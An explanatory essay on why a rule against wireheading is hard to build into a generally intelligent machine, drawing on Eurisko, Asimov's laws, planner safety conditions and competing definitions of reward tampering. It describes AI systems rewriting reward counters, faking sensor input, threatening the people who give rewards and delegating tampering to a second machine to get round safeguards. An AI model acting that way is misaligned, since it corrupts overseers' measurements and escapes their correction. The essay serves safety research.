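# Why "don't wirehead yourself" is hard to implement as a goal in a generally intelligent machine

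## What wireheading is and what the objection claims

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising one's measured reward by taking control of the measurement instead of achieving what the designers meant it to measure. Suppose a hospital program earns a point for every recovery that appears in the patient records. The designers hope it will earn points by treating patients well, but it could wirehead by editing the records. Writers disagree about which less clear cases the word covers.

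An obvious remedy is to give the machine the goal "don't wirehead yourself" alongside its main goal. There is a fairly good reason to think this would be enough. A machine has to understand a lot about itself before it can deliberately find and seize its own reward mechanism, so a machine that can do this should also be able to understand an instruction not to. People follow rules of this kind all the time, as when a student told "don't cheat" understands the rule without asking for a list of forbidden acts.

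The objection is that "don't wirehead yourself", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, is clear enough in English but too vague to build into a machine. The objection also claims that any rule strict enough to replace it would stop the machine from being generally intelligent, meaning able to learn and plan across most kinds of task, including ones its designers did not foresee.

### The rats and the word

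In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the septal area and some other regions of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a small current, which they did repeatedly. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes animals that crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. He cites a 2012 web essay for the grid crossing, not the original paper, so the familiar version of the story may well combine several experiments. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives a slightly more cautious account, in which some of the rats pressed the lever until they died of hunger or thirst.

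The word "wireheading" seems to come from fiction. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces it to Larry Niven's novels, in which addicts run wires into the pleasure centres of their brains and starve in a state of bliss.

The lever, rather than the pleasure, is the part of the story that applies to machines. It stands for any action that produces the reward without whatever normally comes with it. Yampolskiy finds the same pattern, without electrodes, in people who counterfeit money or break into a school's computers to change their grades.

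### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results, such as a chess program that looks several moves ahead. Many agents learn from a reward signal, a number that they receive after acting and are trained to increase. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number from what the agent or its sensors observe.

A boat-racing game illustrates both. The Next Web (2021) describes how two researchers trained a program to play it in 2016. Their reward function gave points for collecting items along the track, and the reward signal was the resulting stream of points. The program found a way to skid in circles, collecting items without limit, and never completed the course. Collecting items was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal of racing well.

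Some researchers call that wireheading, according to The Next Web. It is not wireheading on the definition above, because the program left the scoring alone and earned its points under the existing rules. The wider class is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in any way the designers did not intend. A more capable agent might tamper with the measuring instrument directly. In *The Wirehead Problem*, a video essay on machine intelligence, Tyler imagines a machine whose builders want it to cool the planet and tell it to minimise the readings of a set of thermometers. The machine may find that the best way is to dip the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

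Not every agent has a reward signal. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the comparison with Olds and Milner's rats is exact only for agents that do. Others rank their options by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The example in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. It does so by expected utility:

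EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the machine performs the act, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose a game of chess has utility 3, a game of checkers 2, and no game 0. An act with an even chance of leading to chess or to no game scores 1.5. An act certain to lead to checkers scores 2, so the machine plays checkers.

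A utility function does not remove the problem by itself, because whether the problem remains depends on what the function refers to. Tyler's other example is a machine meant to find as many prime numbers as possible, whose utility function refers to a counter of the primes found so far. The machine can raise the counter without testing any numbers.

The last term, self-modification, means an agent changing its own code, goals, memory or sensors. One example is a program that rewrites its own rules for deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. The two machine cases that Yampolskiy reports come from an early program of this kind.

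### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s to make interesting discoveries in many fields, changing its own heuristics (rules of thumb) and goals as it went. In a 1983 account that Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat said he would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed the rules it used to evaluate its work, so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. Eurisko could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing until Lenat came back.

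Yampolskiy took the other case from Omohundro (2008). Eurisko rated each of its rules by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule arose that only searched the system for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It therefore seemed partly responsible for anything good that happened in the system, and its rating became very high.

These are faults in one old program, and Yampolskiy offers them as little more than proofs of concept. Neither shows a machine that understood what it was doing. The overnight shutdown may not even have been wireheading, because Lenat's account doesn't suggest that Eurisko changed its standards to score better, only that idleness happened to satisfy the new ones.

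The cases are still useful for testing a rule such as "don't change the standards by which you judge your work". It would have prevented the shutdown but not the parasitic rule, which falsified the record of what deserved credit without changing the standards. It would also have stopped Eurisko from changing its own goals, which Lenat had designed it to do. Lenat instead separated the reward function's code from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects this kind of separation to work for early machines but fail for machines far more capable than people.

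### The objection as an argument

The numbered form below is a reconstruction. It joins points that different writers made about neighbouring questions.

1. To follow the instruction, the machine needs a test that sorts possible acts into wireheading and not wireheading.
2. The word does not supply one, because it has no agreed definition and has borderline cases.
3. What makes an act wireheading is that it departs from what the designers wanted, and what they wanted is the very thing they have left unspecified.
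4. A test that names particular parts or acts leaves other routes open, while a ban on all self-modification costs the machine its generality.
5. Nobody can reliably detect breaches, so training cannot enforce the rule.

Therefore nobody can implement "don't wirehead yourself" as an effective rule in a generally intelligent machine.

The objection depends heavily on the claim that the machine needs a test for breaches. This is very plausible for a program whose goals are written by hand, since the engineer has to specify which acts count as breaches. It is much less plausible for a machine that learns from examples. A student who obeys "don't cheat" has no definition of cheating, only a concept that works well enough in most situations. If a machine can pick up a concept in the same way, the lack of a definition matters less, and the objection has to depend on the difficulty of catching breaches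 during training.

The point about the word's meaning combines two complaints, ambiguity and vagueness. If writers use "wireheading" in several distinct senses, the word is ambiguous, and an engineer can fix that by choosing one sense and writing it down. A vague word has borderline cases that no further fact about the case would settle, and these can remain even after a definition is chosen. Many workable rules are vague too. The objector's best answer is probably that a machine built to maximise something will search the borderline cases far more thoroughly than a person would.

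Whether an act counts as wireheading depends on what the designers wanted, and this would be true even if every term were precisely defined. Dipping the thermometers in liquid nitrogen is wireheading if the designers wanted a cooler planet, but the same act is the job they asked for if they wanted to know how the instruments behave in extreme cold. Yampolskiy's list of human cases shows the same dependence. It includes contraception, which defeats the function for which evolution linked sex with pleasure but gives a couple who want no children what they intended.

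Rules that name particular parts or acts are hard to make complete because a machine could wirehead in many ways. Yampolskiy's examples include simulating the press of its reward button, raising the reward for an act from one point to a million, replacing a difficult goal with one that the world would satisfy anyway, feeding its own sensors false data, and manipulating the people who hand out the rewards. Only some of these involve changing the machine's code. A rule against editing the reward function would not cover false sensor data, and a rule that also covered the sensors would not cover manipulating people.

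An exchange on Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups, shows the difficulty of implementing an instruction very close to "don't wirehead yourself". In *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, Tyler (2009) argued with Curt Welch, who held that any learning machine that fully understood what it was, and had the means, would wirehead. Welch suggested keeping the machine from ever experiencing wireheading, by teaching it that self-modification is bad and putting strong pain sensors on the parts it must not touch. But he recognized that the machine could get around these safeguards by building a second machine to perform the operation and strapping itself down so that it could not stop the procedure halfway. Tyler agreed that such measures would never work properly, because the agent would hire another agent for the job or find a way to disable the sensors. He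 thought the only real solution was a machine that did not want to seek reward for its own sake.

Both men were speculating, with no machine on which to test the idea. But the loophole does not depend on details of the hardware. The taught rule covers only what the machine does to itself, and the machine gets just as much reward when something else does it. Omohundro made a related point about self-improvement in general. He allowed that a designer could build in a "revulsion" at changing machine code, and that this would be easy for any one kind of change. The revulsion changes the conditions under which the system chooses, but the system could still make the changes that serve its goals by other means.

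That pushes the rule-writer towards forbidding every kind of self-modification, by any means. But learning a new fact changes an agent's memory, and learning a new skill changes how it will act, so a total ban would forbid learning. It is harder to tell whether a narrower ban could protect the agent's goals and still let it learn, and the numbered argument holds only if no such ban is possible.

The objection does not assume that machines are especially prone to wireheading. Several writers think that capable machines would mostly avoid it without being told. Tomasik (2015) suggests that agents will often avoid it, either because they are too dumb to know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, an instruction not to wirehead is less necessary but no easier to write.

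### Where the comparison with Asimov came from

It is unclear who first made the comparison with Asimov's laws. The parts of the objection that concern self-modification had appeared by 2008 and 2009, in Omohundro's paper and the Usenet thread. Tyler's video essay rejects both a wall around the utility function and a built-in revulsion at changing it, but does not mention Asimov. Yampolskiy does not mention him either, although his paper treats the danger of machines that obey orders literally as a separate problem from wireheading. He also cites a 2011 blog post by Suzanne Gildert, "Pavlov's AI: What did it mean?", and comments that Welch left under it, but not for claims about laws for robots. He takes from the post the claim that artificial learners are as likely as people to take shortcuts to a reward, and from the comments a point about how an agent weighs one reward against another.

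The general doubt about such laws is easier to find. *Implementing Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the three laws in Asimov's stories and argues that no one can currently embed laws of any kind in an AI system. On this view, developers can only nudge a system through training on human feedback, which yields something closer to guidelines. This claim applies to every rule, not just a rule against wireheading, and it leaves open whether the difficulty is in wording the rules or in installing them.

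## Why Asimov's laws could not be programmed as written

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. In most of the stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' brains, so a robot cannot decide to ignore them.

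*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to state all three laws, and it is about how they fail. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, and something near the pool is dangerous to robots. The order was casual, so the Second Law pulls Speedy forward only weakly. Speedy was very expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it back. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two forces balance. One engineer breaks the loop by walking into the deadly heat, so that the First Law makes Speedy rescue him.

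Speedy understands the order and the danger, so the fault is in how strongly each law counts, not in how the laws are worded. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as tests of a design and compares this one to Buridan's ass, the animal that cannot choose between two equal options.

"Don't wirehead yourself" would need a weight too, since it has to work alongside a main goal. If the weight is finite, a large enough reward will outweigh it. If the rule overrides everything else, the machine has to avoid any act with the slightest chance of corrupting a measurement, so it may never act. Clarke finds the same difficulty in the First Law. In the stories, a robot often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk to accept.

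### Vague, ambiguous and ungrounded words

Other stories do depend on what a word means. A word in a rule can be vague, ambiguous or ungrounded, and each defect needs a different repair.

The word "harm" in Asimov's First Law is vague. In one story that Clarke discusses, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. Someone could measure exactly how long she was breathless and still not know whether that counts as harm.

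"Harm" is also ambiguous, because it can mean only physical injury or include hurt feelings. A mind-reading robot in another story takes it in the wider sense, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the correct answers. Designers would also have to choose a meaning for "human". Clarke points out that they could define it by skin colour or accent, and the First Law would then protect only the people who fitted the definition.

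A word is ungrounded when it isn't linked to anything the machine can measure. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov*, a post by a researcher with field experience of rescue robots, describes another researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, and it avoided people because they are warm. Presumably it would also have avoided a radiator, and it might have run into someone in a well-insulated coat.

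Training on examples can produce the same kind of accidental link. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) repeats an old story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognize shadows. The story may be apocryphal, but the mistake is realistic.

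"Don't wirehead yourself" has all three defects. The hospital program that earns points for recorded recoveries shows why it is vague. Suppose that clerks forget to record recoveries and relapses equally often, and that the program can send them reminders. Reminding them equally about both is good record-keeping, while reminding them only about recoveries is rigging the score. But the program might also send sixty reminders about recoveries for every forty about relapses. It is hard to think of another fact about the hospital that would determine the ratio at which wireheading begins.

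The word "yourself" is ambiguous. The rule could mean that the machine must not perform the wireheading, or that it must not be the one whose reward goes up. The first reading allows the machine to have a second machine do the job, which is the loophole Welch described on Usenet. An engineer can close this loophole by writing both readings into the rule.

Grounding is harder, because no sensor detects wireheading. An engineer could log every change to the part of memory that holds the reward, but this log would be an unreliable guide to wireheading, just as heat is an unreliable guide to the presence of people. It would flag a legitimate repair and miss a machine that put its thermometers in liquid nitrogen to get more reward.

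Even when the words in a rule are grounded, the rule covers only what the machine knows about its own acts. Clarke takes an example from a novel in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it. The person who drinks it dies, although neither robot knowingly injured anyone. A large machine could presumably wirehead in the same way if one part altered some data for an innocent-looking reason and another part collected the reward.

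Muehlhauser and Helm quote two machine ethicists, Anderson and Anderson, who insist that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". This is true in the sense that a program checking for harm has to return some answer in every case, including cases where people have no answer. Engineers can still program a vague concept by choosing a precise boundary for it, but they risk choosing a bad one.

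### Harm as a condition on a planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made a serious attempt to draw such a line. They worked with planners, programs that take a description of the world and search for a sequence of actions that makes a goal true. In one of their examples, a program told to get disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They gave the planner two kinds of condition for a user to fill in, rather than a definition of harm.

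The stronger condition is dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement about the world. A plan satisfies it if, after every step j,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ describes the world at the start, and Wⱼ describes it after step j. θ stands for any replacement of the variables in C with particular objects, and ⊨ means that the statement follows from the description. Anything that satisfied C at the start must still satisfy it after every action. For the disk, C is "f is on tape or f is still a file". Deleting a file with no backup makes both halves false, so it breaks the condition.

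The planner checks the effects of each action against each condition before it adds the action to the plan. If it finds a possible violation, it has four repairs:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing that matters and the planner may add it.
- Confront: if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner makes sure that those circumstances do not arise.
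- Evade: the planner arranges for another part of C to hold, so that the effect does no damage.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The first two don't work for the file with no backup, because it exists at the start and deleting it always removes it. So the planner must either copy the file to tape before deleting it or leave it alone. If no safe plan exists, the planner refuses the order.

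The weaker condition, restore(C), applies only to the state of the world at the end of the plan, and the user's order overrides it. For example, a program that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterwards, unless that would conflict with the order.

Dont-disturb therefore always outranks the user's order, and the order always outranks restore, so a planner cannot get stuck at a point where two of them balance, as Speedy did. Dont-disturb conditions also cannot conflict with each other, because they forbid only new violations, and a planner that does nothing satisfies them all.

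The test is exact, and each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition. This is a considerable achievement on a narrow problem, but Weld and Etzioni got this exactness by leaving the hardest part to the user. The user has to think of everything that could go wrong, such as the loss of files without backups, and write a condition for each. The planner contains no representation of why those files matter. Leaving this to users has some merit, since they may have different notions of harm, but the planner then guards only against the harms they list.

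They also left the second half of the First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction, largely unsolved. They considered extending the conditions to other people's actions, so that the planner would prevent anyone from violating them. But the planner has no information about what other people are trying to do, and it might tidy up things they were still using. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

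The method also depends on strong assumptions. The planner's information must be complete and correct, nothing else can change the world, and the description of each action must list all its effects. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the law. They said the most important assumptions to weaken were those of a static world and complete information.

These assumptions matter a lot for wireheading. Suppose an engineer gives Tyler's planet-cooling machine the condition that every thermometer must stay intact. Dipping thermometers in liquid nitrogen need not break them, so that plan could satisfy the condition. A condition against lowering the readings would block the dip but also block cooling the planet. The engineer probably wants each reading to match the temperature of the place it is supposed to measure. A planner with complete information can check this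 easily because it already has the true temperature, but a machine with that information would not need thermometers.

A machine with a good model of cause and effect might predict that the dip would break the match, even without knowing the temperature. This approach seems more promising, but it depends entirely on the model, and the engineer still has to realize that the match is what needs protecting.

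Unlike a planner of this kind, a more capable machine might be able to rewrite its own checks. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a very powerful machine would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and would delete the rule or build new machines without it. They think putting the rule inside the goals would not work either, because the machine would then follow whatever definition of "harm" was in its code. For example, if an engineer defined harm as pain in the nervous system, the machine might remove the pain by altering people's brains.

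### Literal obedience and the very long wish

A machine could obey even a carefully worded instruction in ways nobody intended. Yampolskiy gives the example of a superintelligent machine that literally obeys the order "make all people happy". It could kill everyone, since no unhappy people would remain. It could also lobotomise everyone, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs.

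These results go wrong for different reasons. The smiles are a failure of grounding, because the machine has substituted a visible sign for happiness. The lobotomies and the drugs result from an ambiguity, since "happy" can mean having pleasant feelings or having a life that goes well. Killing everyone would satisfy the order even if "happy" were grounded and unambiguous, because in standard logic "every person is happy" is true when there are no people. To rule that out, the order needs another clause.

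The Open-Source Wish Project tried to supply such clauses by wording common wishes so that a literal-minded genie could not spoil them. Yampolskiy reproduces its wish for immortality, a single sentence of well over two hundred words. The wish asks for a body that heals faster than average by a stated statistical margin, and it limits disabling illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. The wisher can become younger, or die, by repeating a set phrase five times with conscious intent. The final clause defines "year" and "day" by an international standard as of 2006.

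Critics still found the wish too vague, and the project's website carried a long list of corrections. The wish specifies the length of a day, which few people would have disputed, but it does not define "physically healthy", "apparently normal" or "conscious intent". It also asks for a body "containing my current mental state", which a literal genie could take to mean the wisher must never have a new thought.

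Yampolskiy does not think the project can succeed as it stands. Perfect wording would help only with a genie that does exactly as told. A hostile genie would search for the worst outcome that still fitted the words, and a benevolent one with common sense would hardly need the wish. For the literal genie, he suggests developing a language free of vagueness, possibly starting from Loglan or Lojban, two artificial languages based on logic. The new language would also have to describe states of the universe precisely, perhaps down to individual subatomic particles.

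But he also admits that as a wish becomes more formal, the chance of a critical error in its wording grows "exponentially". He gives no calculation and probably uses the word loosely, but simple arithmetic supports the general point. If each clause has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, a ten-clause wish has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-clause wish about 64%. Extra clauses also close loopholes, so a longer wish could still be safer on balance, but a machine that searches for loopholes needs to find only one.

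Clarke saw something similar happen to the laws of robotics. Asimov's stories rely on further laws that he never listed, and Clarke wrote some of them out. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. Another forbids it to help make a robot that the laws do not govern, and a rule of this sort would be needed against Welch's second machine. In a 1985 novel, Asimov added a law that puts humanity above any individual, and a character objects that nobody can point to humanity. Clarke expected any realistic set of laws to be much more complex than Asimov's, and he expected the complexity to make the old problems worse. He concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules.

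Clarke's conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, call his analysis arguably the best on the subject, but they also warn that Asimov wrote fiction, and that laws which fail in every story make for good plots. They agree that no set of rules can cover every situation, but the case for this has to come from arguments that don't depend on Asimov's stories, like the one about missing clauses.

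A more precise language would probably not help much when the concept itself has no clear boundary. Even in a language where every sentence has one structure and every word has one sense, the word for "tall" will have borderline cases. An engineer can remove such cases by stipulation, for example by defining wireheading as any unauthorised change to the memory that holds the reward. But this definition puts the boundary in the wrong place, because it permits the liquid nitrogen.

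Describing the world particle by particle doesn't solve this either. The designers would have to decide which of an enormous number of particle arrangements they would accept, and they have no settled view on most of them. They could not express what they want in any language until they had decided what it was.

A precise rule can still be a useful substitute for a vague one. A speed limit is much more precise than "don't drive dangerously", and it works fairly well, partly because few drivers look for dangerous things to do below the limit, and partly because those who do can still be charged with the vaguer offence of dangerous driving.

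### What courts do with vague rules

Courts apply vague standards every day. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute lists the reasonable speed for every wet road at dusk. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but leaves it unclear whether an electric toy car is a vehicle. Hart thought lawmakers could not eliminate open texture because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

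This is a good reply to the part of the objection about the word's vagueness. A court can settle unclear cases as they come up, so vagueness alone does not make "don't wirehead yourself" unusable.

But unlike the machine in the objection, a court has a judge who shares the purpose of the rule. A judge deciding about the toy car can ask whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to keep children safe, and gains nothing from either answer. If the hospital program decides whether sixty reminders for every forty is acceptable, it has a conflict of interest, because one of the answers brings it more points. A human judge would not have that conflict, but would have to notice the reminders and understand their effect on the records before ruling on them.

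An engineer could instead build the machine to treat every doubtful act as forbidden, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner rejects an action that it cannot make safe. The machine would then reject some useful acts, probably including some honest reminders. It would also have to recognize which acts are doubtful, which requires some of the judge's understanding of what the rule is for. A language model may be able to supply part of this understanding, which is roughly the hope behind recent "robot constitutions" and the ASIMOV benchmark for testing them.

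## Competing definitions of wireheading, tested on the same cases

A judge deciding whether the hospital program's reminders count as wireheading would need some idea of what the term means, and so would a machine judging its own actions. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen definitions. They agree that a machine wireheads when it overwrites its own score, but they disagree about much else.

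An engineer could pick one of these definitions, unless every one either misses acts the designers would want to forbid or has borderline cases of its own. Applying the definitions to the same cases is a fairly simple way to check.

Most of the cases come from Armstrong (2019), in the forum post *Defining AI wireheading*, which imagines a machine that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. It could get more reward in at least six ways:

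- rewrite the counter that holds its reward
- alter the wire that feeds the counter
- threaten the people who decide what goes down the wire
- take over the world's barometers and set them to show high pressure
- build a small dome round each barometer and pump in air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide

Armstrong thinks all of these are clearly wireheading except the carbon dioxide case. Nobody wanted such an atmosphere, so it is a failure of some kind, but he doubts that it should be called wireheading. He also discusses a school that teaches to the test and the boat in the game CoastRunners that skidded in circles collecting points. His remaining two cases are a heroin user and someone who drinks diet soda for the sweetness.

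### The definitions

The broadest definition compares an agent's true utility, which depends on what happens in the world, with its substitute utility, which it calculates from its own, possibly wrong, model of the world. The agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such discrepancies. The distinction matters for the instruction "don't wirehead yourself", because a machine could become wireheaded without wireheading itself, by systematically exploiting a discrepancy it found by accident.

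Tyler describes wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems to get pleasure without doing anything useful. Elsewhere he uses "utility counterfeiting" as the general term and divides it into two kinds. An agent can get utility directly, as the rats did, or manipulate what it senses, which he calls the pornography problem. Yampolskiy adopts this division and calls faking sensory input "indirect wireheading". He thinks people do it all the time with television, novels and video games.

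*Clarifying wireheading terminology* defines wireheading most narrowly, as tampering directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, for example by setting the memory register that holds the reward. It uses separate names for changing the reward function and for feeding that function false inputs.

Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, prefers to classify the whole range of related failures. In a comment under Armstrong's post, he uses "reward hacking" for any case in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. The agent is gaming if it exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and tampering if it modifies that process. He divides tampering by what the agent alters: the reward function, its own observations, or the preferences of a person who gives it feedback.

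*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of tampering more exactly. Designers expect the reward function in the machine to match the one they intended if certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the code alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. It tampers with the function's input if it changes the relationship between the observations and the relevant features of the world "beyond its intended range of variation". A robot that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens is tampering with the input, but one that turns its head is not, because its designers intended it to be able to change its view that way.

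Under Armstrong's own definition, an agent with an implicit goal G wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a narrow channel that its designers meant to measure G, and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. Armstrong checks whether some part of the set-up fits this description and then applies the definition to that part, rather than listing the channels in advance.

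Most of the verdicts below apply a definition to a case its author did not discuss, so some are debatable.

| Case | Utility gap | Counterfeiting | Reward signal only | Gaming or tampering | Narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the counter | Yes | Yes, direct | Yes | Tampering with the reward function | Yes |
| Altering the wire | Yes | Yes, direct | Yes | Tampering with the reward function | Yes |
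| Threatening the people | Yes | Yes, but neither kind fits well | No | Tampering with the person who gives feedback | Yes |
| Resetting the barometers | Yes | Yes, faked input | No | Tampering with the input | Yes |
| Small domes | Yes | Yes, faked input | No | Tampering with the input | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide | Yes, if the machine's model ignores the mix of gases | No | No | Gaming | No |
| CoastRunners boat | Yes | No | No | Gaming | Probably not |
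| Teaching to the test | Yes | No | No | Gaming | Not usually |
| Heroin user | Depends on the user's true utility | Yes, direct | Probably | Tampering with the reward function | Yes, if pleasure is a measure of something else |
| Diet soda | Depends on the drinker's true utility | Depends on what sweetness is for | No | Tampering with the input, if sweetness is there to detect sugar | Depends on the goal |

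### Why the utility gap covers almost everything

The utility gap is the only definition that includes the carbon dioxide, the boat and the school. Suppose the designers wanted higher pressure because it brings better weather, and the machine's model tracks pressure but not the mix of gases. The machine then predicts an excellent result from the carbon dioxide, but the actual result is terrible. The machine has therefore exploited a discrepancy between substitute and true utility.

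Armstrong objects that this definition is far too general because it counts almost every "Goodhart curse" as wireheading. A Goodhart curse occurs when someone pursues a proxy so hard that it no longer tracks the goal. Armstrong does accept that all wireheading is a Goodhart curse, because a wireheading machine always maximises a proxy.

Being too general may not be a fault in a safety rule, since unbreathable air would harm people whether or not the machine had wireheaded. But on this definition, "don't wirehead yourself" means roughly "don't do well by your own measure while doing badly in fact". A machine can follow that only if it already knows what counts as doing badly, and then the instruction adds nothing to its main goal.

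If wireheading is defined by a discrepancy with true utility, whether the human cases count depends on what the person wants. A heroin user who wants nothing but pleasure has no such discrepancy, and so isn't wireheading. Diet soda satisfies a taste for sweetness that presumably evolved to find calories, but most people who drink it want the taste without the calories. Writers who start from the reward system don't have to settle what the user wants. Tyler and Yampolskiy both count addicts as wireheads regardless of what they want, and Everitt and colleagues say that pleasure-giving drugs can be seen as raising the reward directly.

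This makes heroin an easy case, because it acts on the brain's reward system itself. Diet soda is harder to classify because the sweetener acts on the tongue, and the rest of the system then works normally. Anyone who counts faked input as wireheading has to say what the input is for, and reasonable people could disagree about that in the case of diet soda.

### How close to the reward the interference has to be

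The narrowest definition leaves out the barometers, the domes and the threats, because none of them tampers with the signal itself. The reason for this distinction, according to *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, is that false input is a problem for any agent that sees only part of the world, whereas only an embedded agent, one that is itself part of the world it acts on, can change the reward function or the signal. A chess program that can only move pieces, for example, can't tamper with its own score. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from the same kind of agent, which has no explicit separation from its environment and no clear channels for input and output.

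Hibbard argues that the definition of wireheading should include faked input. His example is the delusion box, an imaginary device introduced by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011, which lets an agent change what it observes. An agent with a reward signal can use the box as the rats used the lever. Hibbard thinks the box is also the natural way to extend wireheading to agents that have no reward signal.

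His argument is persuasive if what matters about the rats is the result they achieved, but less so if it is where the wire went. For a rule, the result seems to matter more, since a rule that protects only the reward register would permit both resetting the barometers and using the liquid nitrogen. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses "wireheading" in this wider sense, for an agent that intervenes in how it gets its reward, so that the reward no longer indicates what it was meant to.

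The terms have not settled since. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including reward tampering (direct interference with reward mechanisms) and wireheading (an agent modifying its own reward processing). It is hard to say whether rewriting the counter would be reward tampering or wireheading under these definitions. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, note that some writers use "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function, which makes it one kind of tampering.

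*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies the same behaviour by where the exploit happens. It places reward tampering at the level of the environment, along with rewriting software tests and camera-angle tricks, and manipulation of a judge at the level of the evaluator. Threatening the people who give the reward would presumably also fall at the evaluator level, whereas Everitt's scheme classifies it as tampering.

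This ambiguity is easy to fix but also easy to overlook. If a team that counts false input as wireheading hands a rule against "wireheading" to a team that doesn't, the same wording could stop forbidding most of what the first team meant it to forbid.

### Exploiting a process or changing it

Everitt's distinction between gaming and tampering looks clearer than any of these because it depends only on whether the agent changed the process that produces its reward. The machine that rewrote its counter changed that process, but the boat did not.

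Bugs make it harder to distinguish exploiting a mistake from tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe a flaw in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. The game allows each move, so the agent is at first exploiting a mistake, but by the end it has changed the program that scores it. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The car may not have altered the receiver, but they still class this as input tampering because the reported position no longer relates to the car's actual position in a way the designers intended.

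Their paper states early on that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describes input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false input makes the reward function compute the wrong reward. The two statements can probably be reconciled by specifying what counts as part of the reward process. If the process is only the program that computes the reward, an agent that corrupts the input has gamed it, since the program is intact, but if the process includes the sensors, the agent has tampered with it. With embedded agents, the process may have no obvious boundary.

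*AI Finds A Way* (2026) has the same difficulty with a practical distinction. It divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment has bugs or missing constraints. This helps engineers identify what to repair, but the paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task.

A well-known robot gripper is a borderline case. It learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. It used the arm only in ways its builders allowed and left the camera alone. Under Armstrong's definition, this is a fairly clear case of wireheading, because the camera's view is a narrow channel that no longer measured whether the robot was holding the object. Under Everitt's, it depends on how much the designers meant the view to vary.

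### A definition exact enough to test

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking and give it a mathematical definition. The agent gets its reward from observations, and the chance of an observation can depend on the state of the world and also on what the agent just did. An action is "task-focused" if

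O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is the state of the world after the action, o is the observation, and O gives the probability of that observation. A task-focused action affects the observation only by changing the world. An agent wireheads when it exploits an action that affects the observation even when the state of the world is held fixed.

This gives a test for the weather machine. If two actions leave the atmosphere in exactly the same condition but produce different readings, at least one of them interfered with the measurement.

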